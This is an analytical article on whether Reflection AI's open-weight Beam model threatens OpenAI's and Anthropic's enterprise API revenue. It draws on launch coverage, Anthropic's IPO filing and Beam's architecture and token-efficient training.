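# Beam as a threat to OpenAI's and Anthropic's API business model

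## The argument made in October 2026

Beam is a large language model for coding and for agent work, meaning tasks that a model carries out over many steps with little human involvement. It was developed by Reflection AI, a New York startup backed by the chipmaker Nvidia. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two former Google DeepMind researchers, founded the company in March 2024. Reflection unveiled Beam on 5 October 2026 and eleven days later released it for anyone to download. Around the launch, several journalists argued that a model of this kind could take business from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Both rely heavily on charging other businesses to use models that those businesses cannot download.

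### Weights, tokens and APIs

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them, its active parameters, at each step of producing text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Running a trained model is called inference.

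The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers use the model through a chat application or an API, which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have mostly supplied their models this way (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, Fortune). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so users can modify the model and run it on their own machines or in a rented cloud.

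Journalists often call such models "open source", although a developer can publish weights without publishing the training data. Licences also differ. Beam's is Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use and modification. Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model that Meta released the day before Beam's weights came out, has stricter terms. Products built on it must display its name, and a company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can sell access to the model, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026).

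API providers usually bill by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of one. They count the tokens a customer sends (input) and the tokens the model produces (output), and often charge different prices for the two. What a customer pays for a finished piece of work is therefore

cost per task = (input price × input tokens) + (output price × output tokens).

Marshall gives an example in which each model has a single price per token. One model costs $1 per million tokens and uses 30,000 to repair a bug, for a total of 3 cents. A second costs $2 per million but uses only 10,000 for the same repair, for a total of 2 cents. The second model is therefore cheaper to use despite its higher token price. Reflection's case for Beam depends on this arithmetic, because the company trained Beam to finish tasks in few tokens.

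A company can host an open-weight model itself, on hardware it owns or rents, or buy access by the token from an inference provider, a firm that runs open-weight models on its own servers. Buying from a provider is much like using a closed model's API, except that many firms can sell the same model. Any firm with enough GPUs can offer Beam, whereas offering Claude requires Anthropic's agreement. Muse Spark Open had four sellers on its first day on OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models, and all four listed the same price. Such competition would probably push the price of an open model towards the cost of running it, leaving little room for the margins that closed-model companies use to fund their next training runs.

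Having the weights also makes it possible to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen data or tasks. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* that Reflection published fine-tuning templates along with the weights, as well as compressed versions of the model that need less hardware but lose some quality.

### What the articles claimed

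The argument about OpenAI and Anthropic started before Beam's name was public. On 4 October, Olson (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that Reflection was about to release a strong open-weight model that "could threaten Chinese upstarts and U.S. AI giants alike". Olson wrote that an American open-weight model running on Nvidia chips would give companies a cheaper alternative to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

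The same article contained most of the points needed to rebut the argument. Olson expected the model to lag behind the most advanced American models at first and to compete with the best Chinese open-weight ones. Open-weight models had at times accounted for most usage on platforms that serve many models, but executives and analysts told Axios that these models made up only a small share of enterprise use, where spending is far higher. Laskin, Reflection's chief executive, had already indicated on CNBC that reaching the most advanced capabilities would take time.

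Olson gave two reasons why Beam could be a threat despite the lag. First, unnamed sources said the model would be capable enough for companies to build their own low-cost systems on it. Second, Olson wrote that a lower-tier open model, combined with high-quality company data, can rival the most expensive frontier systems "in certain situations". The article gives no example or measurement to support the second claim. Reflection would use this effect in a product it calls an "AI factory", for which the customer provides its own data and computing power and Reflection supplies the model. Olson wrote that hedge funds and trading firms were keen on the idea, and Reflection had begun testing it with the Shinsegae Group in South Korea.

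*OpenAI and Anthropic Have a New Threat to Worry About* (Wright, 2026), a Gizmodo article, made the argument about business models. It described a little-known startup going after the frontier companies' "bread and butter", sales to businesses through APIs and enterprise subscriptions. The article appeared at 12:30 pm Eastern time on 5 October, hours before the first reports of the unveiling. Wright did not name Beam and took the few available details about the model from the Axios report. The headline is much bolder than the text, which concludes that it was "too soon to say" whether the model would be capable enough to make businesses leave ChatGPT or Claude en masse.

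Wright's one firm prediction did not depend on Beam. Wright wrote that excitement about open models in general would probably push OpenAI and Anthropic to spend less effort on more powerful systems and more on making their existing products affordable, especially with both companies approaching the stock market. This claim is weaker than the headline's and more plausible. A seller can lose revenue to a competitor without losing any customers if it has to cut prices to keep them.

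Forlini's article followed at 3 pm and was the first of these to describe Beam itself. Forlini wrote that large enterprises were "gravitating" to open models because these give them control of data security and costs, even though the models lag proprietary ones in many cases. A companion piece published the same day, *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026), covered data security. The two companies were then competing over zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store a customer's requests and the model's answers, while customers increasingly wanted a guarantee.

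Most of the launch coverage presented Beam as a rival to Chinese models rather than to OpenAI's and Anthropic's. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026), published in Semafor, described it as an option for Western companies and governments that will not or cannot use Chinese models. *Nvidia-Backed Reflection Unveils Open AI Model, Taking on China* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle, included the company's claim to rival leading options in both the US and China, but its specific comparison was with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Reflection conceded that another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was ahead on raw capability.

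Beam hurts OpenAI and Anthropic only if it wins work that they now do or would otherwise have won. If a company switches from GLM-5.2 to Beam, Z.ai loses a user and OpenAI and Anthropic are unaffected.

Nusca (2026), in *The U.S. has a new horse in the race*, wrote in Fortune's newsletter of 6 October that investors would not support a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic if its products were "rapidly becoming low-margin commodities". Beam was the issue's lead story, but Nusca made this remark about the Pentagon's decision to stop using Claude and whether the Pentagon would miss it. On 7 October, Stenlund (2026) called Reflection a possible growing competitor to OpenAI and Anthropic in *OpenAI och Anthropic har fått en ny konkurrent*, an article on the Swedish site Realtid. The article drew partly on a New York Times DealBook piece from the day before. Stenlund wrote that Beam would be a significant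 breakthrough for an American open-weight model if it established itself among the best performers.

Reflection released the weights on 16 October. The forecasting company FutureSearch then noted that Beam ranked tenth among open-weight models on a combined benchmark, and found that its forecasts for Reflection "did not reveal a very promising picture". Investors in Anthropic do not seem to have been alarmed by Beam. On 11 November Parekh (2026), in *'Cleared for Takeoff' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Nvidia. ARD #204*, relayed a Bloomberg report that orders for Anthropic's share offering were several times the number of shares on sale, at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. This demand is evidence of what investors believed a month after the launch, but it is weaker evidence that they were right, and the offering would have drawn buyers for many reasons unrelated to open models.

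*I'm the cofounder of the world's largest platform to run open models* (Morgan, 2026) supported the broader case. Morgan runs Ollama, whose software lets people run open models on their own machines. He described a financial technology firm that had spent 60% of its annual budget three months into a contract for a frontier model, a rate that would use up the budget in five months. Morgan has an obvious interest in the story, and a single unnamed customer is thin evidence, but the complaint explains why a buyer might consider a weaker model.

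### The premises

None of these writers set the argument out in full. Put together, their articles suggest something like this:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the fees that businesses pay to use their models.
2. Beam is good enough for much of the work those businesses pay for.
3. Running Beam costs less than buying the same work from OpenAI or Anthropic.
4. Where Beam falls short, a company can narrow the gap with its own data.
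5. Buyers who avoid Chinese models will accept an American one.
6. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot easily respond.
7. Reflection will keep releasing new versions that stay competitive.

The claim that the companies depend on business fees is the least controversial of these. Wright asserted it, and Axios had written much the same in July, during a dispute over open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as alone in defending a closed-model business on which OpenAI and Google also still depend. It is harder to tell how much of each company's revenue is exposed, because a business subscription to ChatGPT or Claude includes a finished product as well as access to a model.

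The argument requires Beam to do the same tasks well enough and at a lower cost, because a cheaper model that cannot do the work saves customers nothing. Reflection's launch claims do not establish this, because they mainly compare Beam with other open models. Constantin reported that Beam matched GLM-5.2 on reasoning benchmarks with three to four times less inference compute, a figure Reflection described as approximate and not as a measured cost. Forlini reported a similar ratio against open models from Western companies. Neither figure compares Beam with Claude or OpenAI's closed models, which the customers in question now buy.

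The argument needs the premise about company data only to the extent that Beam is not already good enough for most paid work. If Beam falls short, the argument depends heavily on how common Olson's "certain situations" are.

Olson and Wright both relied on the idea that buyers are waiting for an American open model. Olson wrote that banks and the Pentagon balk at capable Chinese models because of security risks, and Wright wrote that most major American companies hesitate to give sensitive customer information to a developer with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. But a company that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers need not send the developer any data. The remaining worries, such as hidden flaws in the model or the rules of a government contract, are real but narrower than Wright's wording suggests.

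Nobody in October argued at length that the two companies cannot respond, and Wright's prediction assumes they can. If they cut prices, a weaker version of the argument still holds, in which they keep their customers but earn lower margins. Other responses, such as better data guarantees, might cost them much less.

The last premise distinguishes a threat from Beam from a threat from open models generally. Reflection cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so Beam will remain available whatever happens to the company, but it will become outdated. If Reflection stopped releasing models, customers who had built on Beam could move to another open model, perhaps one from Meta or from Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. OpenAI and Anthropic would then still face competition from open models, but not from Reflection. Meta's release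 a day before Beam's weights therefore strengthens the general argument but makes Beam less special.

### Why lagging the frontier does not settle the matter

Beam trails the best closed models, as Olson expected, but that alone does not refute the argument. Customers pay to get tasks done, and many tasks do not need the best model.

The trade-off is simple to write down. Suppose a correctly finished task is worth *v* to a company, counting the damage it avoids when the task does not go wrong. The closed model succeeds with probability *p*₁ at a cost of *c*₁ per attempt, and Beam with the lower probability *p*₂ at the lower cost *c*₂. The company does better with Beam whenever

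*c*₁ − *c*₂ > *v* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂),

that is, whenever the saving exceeds the value of the successes it gives up. Take invented numbers: the closed model succeeds 95% of the time and costs 40 cents, and Beam succeeds 90% of the time and costs 10 cents. For a task worth $2, such as sorting a customer's email, Beam saves 30 cents and gives up 10 cents' worth of successes, so the company should choose Beam. For a task worth $200, the same five points of reliability are worth $10, and the saving of 30 cents is irrelevant. The gap between the two models is identical in both cases.

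Companies already divide their work in roughly this way. According to The Information's *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic's Invasion of Slack*, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said the company was holding its AI spending flat despite rising usage by experimenting with open models, including GLM-5.2. Reflection claims rough parity with GLM-5.2, so this is an example of a model of about Beam's standard absorbing growth that might otherwise have gone to a closed-model company. However, Armstrong did not say how much work had moved, and Coinbase's AI spending was steady, not falling.

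Besides reliability and price, a customer may consider who can see its data. *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用，微软借机争夺企业客户*, 李's summary of reporting by The Information, says that Nvidia was using Claude Fable, Anthropic's flagship, only for less sensitive tasks such as open-source software, and its own Nemotron models for core business such as monitoring its supply chain. Nvidia kept the important work in-house because it cared more about who could see the data. It is an unusual customer, since it develops open models and invests in Reflection. The article also says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models remain hard to replace in the short term for enterprise automation and legal research.

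So the size of Beam's lag matters less than which tasks it affects. If businesses spend most of their money on long, difficult tasks where a few points of reliability are worth a lot, a cheaper, weaker model could take a large share of their requests but only a small share of their spending. Olson's figures are consistent with this, since open models sometimes had most of the usage on shared platforms but little of the enterprise market.

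American open models were available before Beam, which weakens the defense that enterprises stayed away because the best open models were Chinese and that Beam removes this obstacle. Forlini noted that Nvidia's Nemotron was the highest-ranked American model on OpenRouter's list of open models, and that the next American entry was OpenAI's gpt-oss, in 19th place. If those models left the enterprise market largely untouched, defenders must argue that they were too weak or too costly to run and that Beam is neither. Otherwise, the developer's nationality was not the main reason enterprises stayed with OpenAI and Anthropic.

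## What OpenAI and Anthropic earn from business customers

The first premise is correct. OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on fees from businesses, and Anthropic depends on them more. How much of that revenue Beam could take depends on what those businesses are paying for.

Anthropic has published far more about its finances than OpenAI has. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public, and it added third-quarter results on 2 November. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from executives' remarks and leaks. Its president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that the company could be ready to go public in 2027, according to 第一财经's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026).

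### Revenue and growth

Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 alone exceeded the 2025 total. The quarterly figures below come from Rijo and from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Some first-quarter figures were calculated by subtraction from totals for longer periods.

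| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Compute and infrastructure costs | Operating result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–March | $4.7bn | 132% | $3.4bn | $1.7bn loss |
| April–June | $11.6bn | 144% | $5.6bn | $1.0bn profit |
| July–September | $17.0bn | 47% | $9.9bn | $0.6bn loss |

Beam did not cause the slowdown in the third quarter, which ended five days before Reflection unveiled the model. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue, its current rate projected over a full year, rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. Beam's weights had been available for only two weeks by then, so the October figure is weak evidence of Beam's effect.

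Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. About 11,900 customers each paid it at least $100,000 in the year to September, and together they supplied 74% of its revenue. The other 40 million or so customers include small firms as well as individuals, so the share from businesses is probably higher than 74%.

Consumers supplied about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026. In August, finance chief Sarah Friar told investors that most revenue now came from enterprises, which the company had not expected until the end of the year, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026). Enterprise revenue grew 32% in July alone. IT之家 reports that consumer revenue grew 20% that month, while 杨, in *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*, gives 20% as the growth for the whole company. If 杨 is right and the consumer and enterprise businesses were about equal in size, consumer revenue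 grew only about 8%.

Later figures for OpenAI are less consistent. Mills (2026), in *Scoop: OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, cites sources who said enterprise sales had more than doubled since July. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, gives a revised recurring figure of about $50 billion and attributes part of the difference to accounting. Blake also reports Brockman's statement that third-quarter revenue rose roughly 50% to about $10 billion. That is about $40 billion a year, which fits the $50 billion figure better than the $70 billion one.

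The two companies also count sales through cloud companies differently. When a customer buys $1 of tokens through one, OpenAI records only its cut, about 20 cents, while Anthropic records the whole dollar, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic treats the cloud company's fee as a marketing cost. Reuters put that fee at about 16 cents per dollar in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. At that rate, deducting the fees would cut Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $1.3 billion, to $15.7 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI's.

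For every $1 that customers stop spending on its tokens through a cloud company, OpenAI loses roughly 20 cents of income, while Anthropic loses roughly 84 cents.

### What a downloaded model replaces

Revenue from API tokens is the most exposed to Beam, because the customer has already written the software and needs only a model to answer its requests. If an inference provider sells Beam, the customer can send the requests there instead, although it will have to rewrite some instructions and test the results.

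A seat in a chat product includes an application that employees can use immediately, as well as a model. Anthropic's Team plan costs $20 to $25 per user per month for a standard seat, and its application connects to services such as Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Beam comes with neither an application nor these connections. A company could build or buy an equivalent around Beam, but at $20 a seat, the savings might not justify the work of replacing the product as well as the model.

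Coding agents fall between the two. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, reads a company's code, edits files and runs tests. Reflection built Beam for this kind of work, but the model needs a program around it to carry out those steps. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note written before the S-1, put Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and growing. PitchBook argued that companies had built Claude Code so deeply into their systems for testing, releasing and approving software that they would not replace it with a better or cheaper model. In its view, open-weight models are narrowing the gap on benchmarks but do not provide the same integration and support.

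PitchBook's point applies to a company that downloads the weights and starts from nothing, but much less to a rival product that already has the layer. Cursor, a coding tool that competes with Claude Code, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. A programmer can therefore move work from Claude Code to a model built on open weights without ever handling the weights. Other companies' products built on Beam could reduce Anthropic's product revenue in the same way, though more slowly than Beam could reduce its API revenue.

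Customers who buy through Amazon, Google and Microsoft are mostly buying the same tokens, so these sales are a channel rather than a separate product. According to 龙, the channel carried 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. McEachran (2026) reported in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that the share was 48% for January to September 2026.

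Buying through a cloud company probably makes Claude easier to replace. The customer already has a contract, a billing arrangement and security approval with the cloud company, which can offer other models on the same terms. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that the cloud companies can see its prices, and that this may affect how hard they promote its models. Amazon and Google compete with Anthropic, but they also own stakes in it and supply its computing power, so they gain from Claude's success in ways they would not from Beam's.

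The S-1 divides revenue differently, into usage-based revenue, which was $26.3 billion (79% of the total) in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions, which were $6.9 billion (21%). Subscriptions were about 17% of revenue in 2025, based on the amounts in 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026), which also reports that Anthropic expects usage to remain the "vast majority".

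Only part of the 79% is API revenue that Beam could replace directly, and the published figures do not show how much. Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan charges for each seat and then bills employees' usage at API rates, so an employee who spends the day in Claude Code can generate usage-based revenue through a finished product.

Beam is also a poor fit for customers who want to copy the strongest model they can. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reported that some outside experts believe much of this was distillation, which means querying a model a vast number of times to train another one.

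There is no comparable split for OpenAI. Blake attributes the growth in its business revenue to coding agents, the GPT-5.6 Sol model and ChatGPT Work, its product for office tasks. If that is right, a good part of the growth came from finished products. Those products and its large consumer business make OpenAI less exposed than Anthropic to a model that companies run themselves.

### What a lost customer costs

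Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of supplying a product, is the usual measure of how much a company loses on each sale. Sacra points out that Anthropic's gross margin cannot be calculated from its published costs, because its compute and infrastructure spending covers more than serving customers. That spending was equal to 58% of revenue in the third quarter, so a rough lower bound for the margin is 42%, before smaller direct costs such as support, even if all of the spending went on answering customers' requests.

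That remainder is the margin that competing sellers of an open model would put under pressure.

In the short run, Anthropic could probably lose some business without losing much profit. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company blamed its operating loss mainly on computing capacity rented under short-term deals, which costs much more than capacity under long ones. It spent $5 billion on short-term capacity that quarter. With fewer customers, it could have rented less of its most expensive capacity. Excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges, Anthropic was still profitable, with a margin of 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter.

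The cushion will shrink as long-term contracts for computing capacity replace short-term ones. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, and $69.8 billion of it falls due in the 12 months after September. Fried noted that these contracts require minimum payments regardless of how much capacity Anthropic uses, while many of its customers pay by usage and make no multiyear commitment. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet recorded, or about eleven weeks of sales at the third quarter's rate. Losing customers to open models would therefore hurt Anthropic more in later years than it would have in 2026.

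### The customers most able to leave

Wright supported the October argument with two facts about Anthropic's customers: more than 500 businesses were each spending over $1 million a year by February, and two unnamed customers had supplied a quarter of its 2025 revenue. If those two had moved half of their spending elsewhere, Anthropic would have lost

0.5 × 25% = 12.5% of its revenue.

According to the filing, each customer's share is 12%, so the loss is 12%, or about $550 million. Two purchasing decisions could have caused this loss. According to 龙, Anthropic warned investors that most of its large customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time.

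The 2025 figure is out of date, though. No customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest accounted for about 25% over that period and 21% in the third quarter. If all five had moved half their spending elsewhere in that quarter, Anthropic would have lost about $1.8 billion in revenue, but its revenue would still have grown by 31% instead of 47%. Its operating loss, however, could have reached $2.3 billion if no costs had fallen. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, concludes that customer concentration is not a major issue. That seems right if only one or two customers leave.

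The much larger group of customers below the top five matters more for Beam. By October nearly 2,000 customers were paying Anthropic at least $1 million a year and 250 were paying at least $10 million, according to Fried. These customers have the most to gain from switching, because much of the cost of switching is fixed. Engineers have to test the new model, connect it and keep it working, however many requests it handles.

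Suppose that this work costs $1 million a year and that an open model does the same tasks for half the price. A customer spending $100,000 a year on Claude would save only $50,000, so it should stay. A customer spending $10 million would save $5 million and come out $4 million ahead. These numbers are invented, but any fixed cost of switching puts revenue from large customers at greater risk than revenue from small ones. Switching also costs less for companies that already employ people who can evaluate and run models.

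The two largest customers of 2025 may have been this sort of company. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) cites an earlier report that some investors guessed they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, though neither guess has been confirmed. Both products already let users choose among models from several developers, so moving work away from Claude would require little new engineering. Cursor has also built its own model, Composer, from another developer's open weights.

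Companies like these also have a reason besides price to leave Anthropic, which sells products that compete with theirs. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal. A customer that can leave Anthropic can switch to another closed model as easily as to Beam, in which case Anthropic loses business but OpenAI does not.

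Azhar's figures suggest that many customers will want to do that. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. Customers evidently change models often, which should help a newcomer, but they usually change to the newest and most capable model.

Ordinary large companies have less reason to switch. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and in the third quarter those payments made up less than 0.1% of these customers' total expenses. Halving the bill would save them less than 0.05% of their costs. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, calling the risk of enterprises switching to cheaper models "existential". For now that risk looks greatest among companies that resell AI in their own products, since model fees are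 likely to be one of their largest costs.

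## How Beam was built to use fewer tokens

A company can cut its cost per task by paying less for each token or, as in Marshall's bug-repair example, by using fewer tokens. Beam's architecture reduces the computation needed for each token, which lets sellers charge less, and Reflection trained the model to avoid producing unnecessary tokens.

### Active parameters and memory

Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which keeps most of its weights in separate blocks, called experts, and passes each token through only a few of them. An ordinary "dense" model uses every weight for every token. Beam has 52 layers, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and 49 of them contain 256 experts each. In each of those 49 layers, a small component called a router scores the experts for the current token and sends the token to eight of them. The experts' division of work emerges during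 training, without anyone assigning them subjects.

With the parts that every token uses, the active parameters come to 23.4 billion out of 501.3 billion, or 4.7%. Each active parameter requires about two arithmetic operations per token, a multiplication and an addition:

Beam: 2 × 23.4 billion ≈ 47 billion operations per token

Dense model of the same size: 2 × 501.3 billion ≈ 1,003 billion operations per token

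The router has to spread tokens evenly to get the full benefit, because the chips that hold a heavily used expert would otherwise delay the other chips. Reflection adjusted the routing throughout pretraining, and by the end the busiest expert in a layer handled on average 4% more tokens than an equal share.

The operator has to keep all 501 billion weights in memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token. At two bytes per weight they take up about 934 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte), and one of Nvidia's B300 chips holds about 269 GiB. Beam therefore needs a large model's hardware, even though it does only as much computation as a much smaller model. That should suit an inference provider, whose many customers keep the chips busy, better than a company that sends a few requests an hour.

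Reflection also tried to reduce the computation needed for long inputs. Beam can handle about a million tokens at once, enough for a large body of code. Models use a mechanism called attention to relate each new token to earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. In Beam, five of every six attention layers cover only the last 512 tokens, and the sixth covers the entire text so far.

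### Training

Reflection pretrained Beam to predict the next token in 23.8 trillion tokens of text. About 13.7 trillion of those were distinct, because Reflection repeated the sources it valued most. Code made up 35% of the total, English web pages another 35%, and science, mathematics and engineering 24%. This stage took 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. A shorter stage then let Beam handle longer texts.

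Reinforcement learning followed. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a software bug, and an automatic check grades the result, often by running tests. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in the better attempts more likely. Reflection ran more than 100 million attempts over about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GB300 chips. That comes to about 294,000 chip-days, more than twice the roughly 135,000 used for pretraining.

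Reflection started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million. It removed tasks that the model almost always solved or almost always failed, since the model learns little from either kind. The median attempt took about 12 minutes, but about 2% took more than an hour, so Reflection updated the weights while slow attempts were still running.

This run produced a model specialized in reasoning and agent work. Reflection trained a second model for safety and general behavior, then combined the two by training a single model to imitate both, a form of distillation.

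### The penalty on tokens

The token penalty was part of the grading in reinforcement learning. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Reflection gives the model an effort setting, which determines how many tokens it may use.
2. The model works on the task. If it uses up the budget, the attempt ends and earns no credit for correctness.
3. If the model finishes within the budget, the automatic check decides whether the result is correct.
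4. Reflection subtracts a length cost, which rises in proportion to the tokens used. Of two correct attempts, the shorter one scores higher.
5. Training shifts the weights towards the attempts with higher scores.

The technical report is somewhat inconsistent about where the length penalty begins. One passage describes a simple linear penalty, and another describes a penalty on unnecessary tokens beyond the budget.

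Ioannis Antonoglou, Reflection's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Marshall that a team that applies such a penalty "naively" gets a model that "will just learn to not solve the task". Producing few tokens is easier than doing the work. A simplified score shows why:

score = *C* − λ*L*

Here *C* is 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, *L* is the number of tokens in thousands, and λ is the penalty per thousand. Suppose λ is 0.01, a serious attempt takes 40,000 tokens, and the model can give up after 1,000. If a serious attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its average score is *p* − 0.40. Giving up scores −0.01. Trying therefore scores higher only if *p* is above 0.39. Early in training, when the model might succeed 20% of the time, it scores better by giving up. If its success rate reaches 70%, it scores better by trying, and the penalty then favors shorter solutions.

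Antonoglou said Reflection avoided the problem by running a very large amount of reinforcement learning, after which a model learns to solve tasks and be brief at the same time. In the example, practice raises *p* above the threshold. But more training cannot be the whole explanation, because if the penalty is too high at the start, it will only make the model give up more reliably. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model that generates search queries. Under a fixed length penalty, continued training eventually removed the model's reasoning faster than it could learn to keep its queries tied to the input.

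Reflection's choice of tasks probably helped. When every attempt at a task fails, the attempts differ only in length, so training favors the shortest one. Reflection avoided many of these cases by removing tasks that were far too hard.

Other researchers have changed the penalty itself. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a standard version in which a wrong answer scores zero whatever its length, and only correct answers lose points for being long. As long as a correct answer still scores above zero, giving up never scores higher than trying. But the paper also notes that simply adding a length penalty to the score for correctness often makes models perform worse. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes one method that also switches the penalty off when accuracy drops.

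Reflection instead kept the length penalty on failed attempts. This increases the risk that the model learns to give up early, but it may also make the model cheaper to use, because customers pay for the tokens in failed attempts too.

The results suggest that Beam did not learn to give up. Its scores rose, while its typical response length stayed fairly stable whenever the mix of tasks did. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, it solved 35% of tasks at the highest effort setting when the run was 79% complete and 41% at the end. Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, it reached similar scores with fewer tokens and higher scores with a similar number.

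The evidence does not support Antonoglou's stronger claim to Marshall that "You don't give up anything." Beam scores higher on DeepSWE at higher effort settings, so a customer who lowers the setting to save tokens will lose some accuracy. Reflection ran its main published evaluations at a setting of 512, the highest on its DeepSWE chart, so buyers should not expect both those scores and the token counts of a lower setting. To find out whether the penalty itself made Beam less capable, Reflection would have to compare Beam with a model trained in the same way without the penalty.

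### Three to four times less compute

Reflection's best-known efficiency claim is that Beam needs three to four times less inference compute than comparable models. Press accounts differ on which models those are: Constantin named GLM-5.2, while Forlini wrote of open models from Western companies. Pogorelec (2026), in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*, also names GLM-5.2, reporting that Reflection's announcement of 5 October compared the two models on advanced reasoning benchmarks. The technical report refers more loosely to "many models of its class" and does not name them alongside the figure. The claim is best read as applying to GLM-5.2 on reasoning tests. Forlini's version may come from a chart in the October announcement that also covers Western models.

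Pogorelec reports that Reflection estimated the figure with a formula:

compute = 2 × active parameters × average tokens generated

GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters, about 1.7 times as many as Beam, which accounts for a good part of the difference. For the total difference to be three to four times, GLM-5.2 must also have generated about 1.8 to 2.3 times as many tokens, so Beam generated roughly 43% to 57% fewer.

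Using fewer tokens directly lowers the bill of a customer who pays by the token. Less computation per token lowers the seller's costs, so the customer benefits only if the seller cuts its price. If Beam and GLM-5.2 cost the same per token, the customer's bill for output would fall by about half, rather than the two-thirds to three-quarters implied by the headline figure.

The formula also leaves out the computation needed to process the prompt. That may matter little for a short mathematics question, but Reflection built Beam for agents, which read a great deal. At every step, an agent sends the model the conversation so far, plus new material such as files and test results. Servers can store their earlier work on the conversation and reuse it. In Reflection's reinforcement learning run, they did this for more than 94% of the input, but for much of the run the model still processed more new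 input tokens than it generated.

Suppose an agent reads 200,000 tokens at $1 per million and writes 20,000 at $4 per million. The task costs 20 cents for input and 8 cents for output, or 28 cents in total. Halving the output saves 4 cents, a seventh of the total. The real saving could be larger, since a model that writes less also has less of its own text to reread, and one that finishes in fewer steps sends fewer requests.

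The formula also omits attention, which takes more compute as an agent's conversation gets longer. Beam's short-range attention layers should reduce that compute, so the omission does not necessarily favor Beam. A fair comparison would also have to count the compute that GLM-5.2's design saves.

The last omission is the overhead of serving a model, including moving weights and data around the hardware. Reflection notes in the technical report that producing text with a large mixture-of-experts model is limited by memory, and that most of a chip's computing power sits idle. Cutting the number of calculations by two-thirds therefore may not cut the cost by as much. In one of Reflection's tests at equal speed per user, a compressed version of Beam on four chips produced six times as much text per chip as the uncompressed version on eight, although the formula would give both versions the same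 compute for the same answer.

### DeepSeek and other missing comparisons

According to Marshall, Reflection's chart of scores against tokens generated includes three Chinese models (GLM-5.2 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8) and three American ones (Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Meta's Muse Glimmer). It does not include DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known for efficiency.

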